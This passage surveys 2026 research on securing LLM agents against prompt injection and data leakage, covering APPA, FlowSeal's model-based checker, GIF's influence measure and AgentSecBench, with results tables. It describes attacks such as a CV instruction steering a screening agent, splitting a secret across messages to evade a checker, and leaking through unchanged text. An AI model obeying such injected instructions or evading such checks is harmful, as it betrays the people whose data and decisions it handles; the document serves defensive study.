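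The evaluation used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, a public set of security tests, and Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash each attempted every task five times under each of two system prompts, one of which encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in what it read. With APPA's checks on, no attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. With the checks off, attacks succeeded in 30% to 38% of Bench-Corp episodes.

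Agents complete many of their tasks only because the system gives them ways to continue after a block. On Bench-Corp, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without temporary branches and 35% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. FIDES completed 36% to 46% of tasks and let attacks through in 26% to 35% of episodes, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote its policies themselves and left out several rules that the tasks tested.

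No attack succeeded in those 1,320 episodes, but they consist of 44 tasks repeated 30 times, and Kravchenko and colleagues say that the repetitions are not independent tasks. If the episodes were independent random draws from the agent's future work, we could say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.23% of attacks on that work would succeed. If every repetition of a task were bound to end the same way, there would be only 44 results, and the upper bound would be about 6.6%. Even that bound assumes that the 44 tasks were picked at random from the future work, but people designed them, 20 of them specifically to exercise mechanisms like APPA's.

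### A language model as the judge

A program can compare a score with 49 in one line of code, but deciding whether a freely written letter reveals something in a record takes judgement. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use a language model to make that decision. Their system, FlowSeal, runs software outside the agent that intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. If the recipient is neither authorised nor barred, the software sends the proposed text and the relevant protected records to a separate model, which returns "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the agent's conversation, so a persuasive correspondent can't argue with it directly.

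Shim and colleagues prove that text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the checker wrongly classifies it as safe. This error is hard to avoid because the text may not show that it was derived from the record. For example, if the agent requests receipts only when the score is 33 or more, the request derives from the score, but the checker has only a routine sentence to compare with a record containing the number 57.

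The checker's error rate therefore has to be measured. Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, using an attack that presents disclosure as ordinary shared work. They also replaced the checker with a fixed answer.

| Checker | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
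| Always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The checker prevented most of the leaks and only slightly reduced the number of completed tasks. The difference between 0.5% and 1.3% is probably noise, since blocking everything shouldn't leak more than blocking some things. The leak rate was between 0% and 3.3% across all eight attacks tested. One of these attacks gets the agent to reveal facts through what it leaves unchanged. It extracted 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent protected only by a detailed prompt, and 2.3% from one with FlowSeal.

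FlowSeal did much worse at releasing what it should. In scenarios where the person concerned would consent to the disclosure if asked, agents with FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agents asking for consent less often. An insurer with the same problem would fail to send many of the notices the regulator requires.

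They also warn that someone could split one fact across several messages, each of which looks harmless to the checker. A running total like OCELOT's is meant to prevent this, but it would need a reliable estimate of how much each piece reveals.

### Measuring influence inside the model

OCELOT, APPA and FlowSeal work on the text that goes into or comes out of the agent's model. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure which parts of the input influenced the output, so that one secret in the context window doesn't make every later sentence suspect.

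They take a passage in the prompt, such as the fraud score, and add a little random noise to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They then ask how much the next token would reveal about that noise. The exact answer is a mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from seeing another, and it is too expensive to compute for a large model. They replace it with a simpler formula,

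$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M)$$

where $\tau$ is the variance of the noise, $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ is a matrix computed from the model's derivatives. $M$ records how strongly a small change in each direction shifts the probabilities of the next token.

In one example, an agent screening job applicants obeys an instruction in a CV to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. Of the information flowing into the recommendation, the method attributes 82 bits to the instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. A policy could reject the recommendation because untrusted text influenced it more than the criteria did.

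Štorek and colleagues prove that the formula doesn't underestimate the true flow, apart from an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$ as the noise approaches zero. They assume that the model behaves smoothly near the prompt. The proof assistant Lean checked the mathematics, but they note that this doesn't verify any deployed model.

The guarantee is local, meaning that the theorem covers only vanishingly small changes. Changing the fraud score from 20 to 50 replaces tokens, which is a jump of fixed size, so a low value doesn't prove that the letter would have been the same under another score. The bits also measure information about the added noise, so they can't go into a leakage budget. The formula can return more than 6 bits, which is the most that a fraud score can leak.

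The method looks more useful for deciding where to check. On three benchmarks and six open-weight models, including versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, it had near-perfect recall, meaning it flagged almost all the real violations. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so Štorek and colleagues also combined the method with a small language model as a judge. The combination matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on a score that penalises false alarms, at up to 81 times lower cost. Flows measured on a small model also resembled those in models up to 200 times larger. That would help an insurer that can't see the weights of the model it rents, but the proof doesn't carry over from one model to another.

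### Testing a rule that permits some leakage

If some information may get out, a test can't treat every difference between two runs as a failure. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, propose a definition for this case and build tests on it. Let $\mathrm{Bad}(Y)$ be 1 if the output $Y$ contains a particular forbidden event, and let $L(O)$ be the part of an untrusted input $O$ that the policy allows to matter. For any input $O$ from an attacker and any harmless input $O_0$ with $L(O) = L(O_0)$, they require

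$$\big|\Pr[\mathrm{Bad}(Y)=1 \mid O] - \Pr[\mathrm{Bad}(Y)=1 \mid O_0]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

$L$ plays the same role as $D$, the permitted part of the score in the insurer's rule. But this condition compares the probability of only one forbidden event, not of every possible letter as the insurer's rule does. If the forbidden event is "the letter contains the score", an agent that only hints at the score can still meet the condition.

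Their tests cover injected instructions, another customer's secrets and forbidden tools, with eight attacks of each kind, each paired with a harmless case. They tested six defences on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, in 576 runs in all. In the test for secrets, a document belonging to another customer contained a canary. Without a defence, the models revealed the canary in 3 of 16 attacked runs. With markers indicating that the document should be treated as data, they revealed it in 9 of 16. When software removed the canary before the model read the document, they never revealed it.

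Alpay and Alpay also record whether the canary was still in the model's input, so they can tell whether a model withheld the secret or simply didn't have it. As with any canary, the search would miss a paraphrase, and sixteen runs on models this small are weak evidence about the agents that businesses use. The policy in these tests also forbade revealing any of the secret, so they don't cover information that an agent may reveal in part, like the fraud score.

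The insurer can test for that with pairs of scores for which its rule requires matching letters, such as 50 and 60 or 20 and 48. An agent that requests documents at scores of 33 or more would fail only the second pair, and one that arranges a home visit at 57 or more would fail only the first, so the suite needs both.
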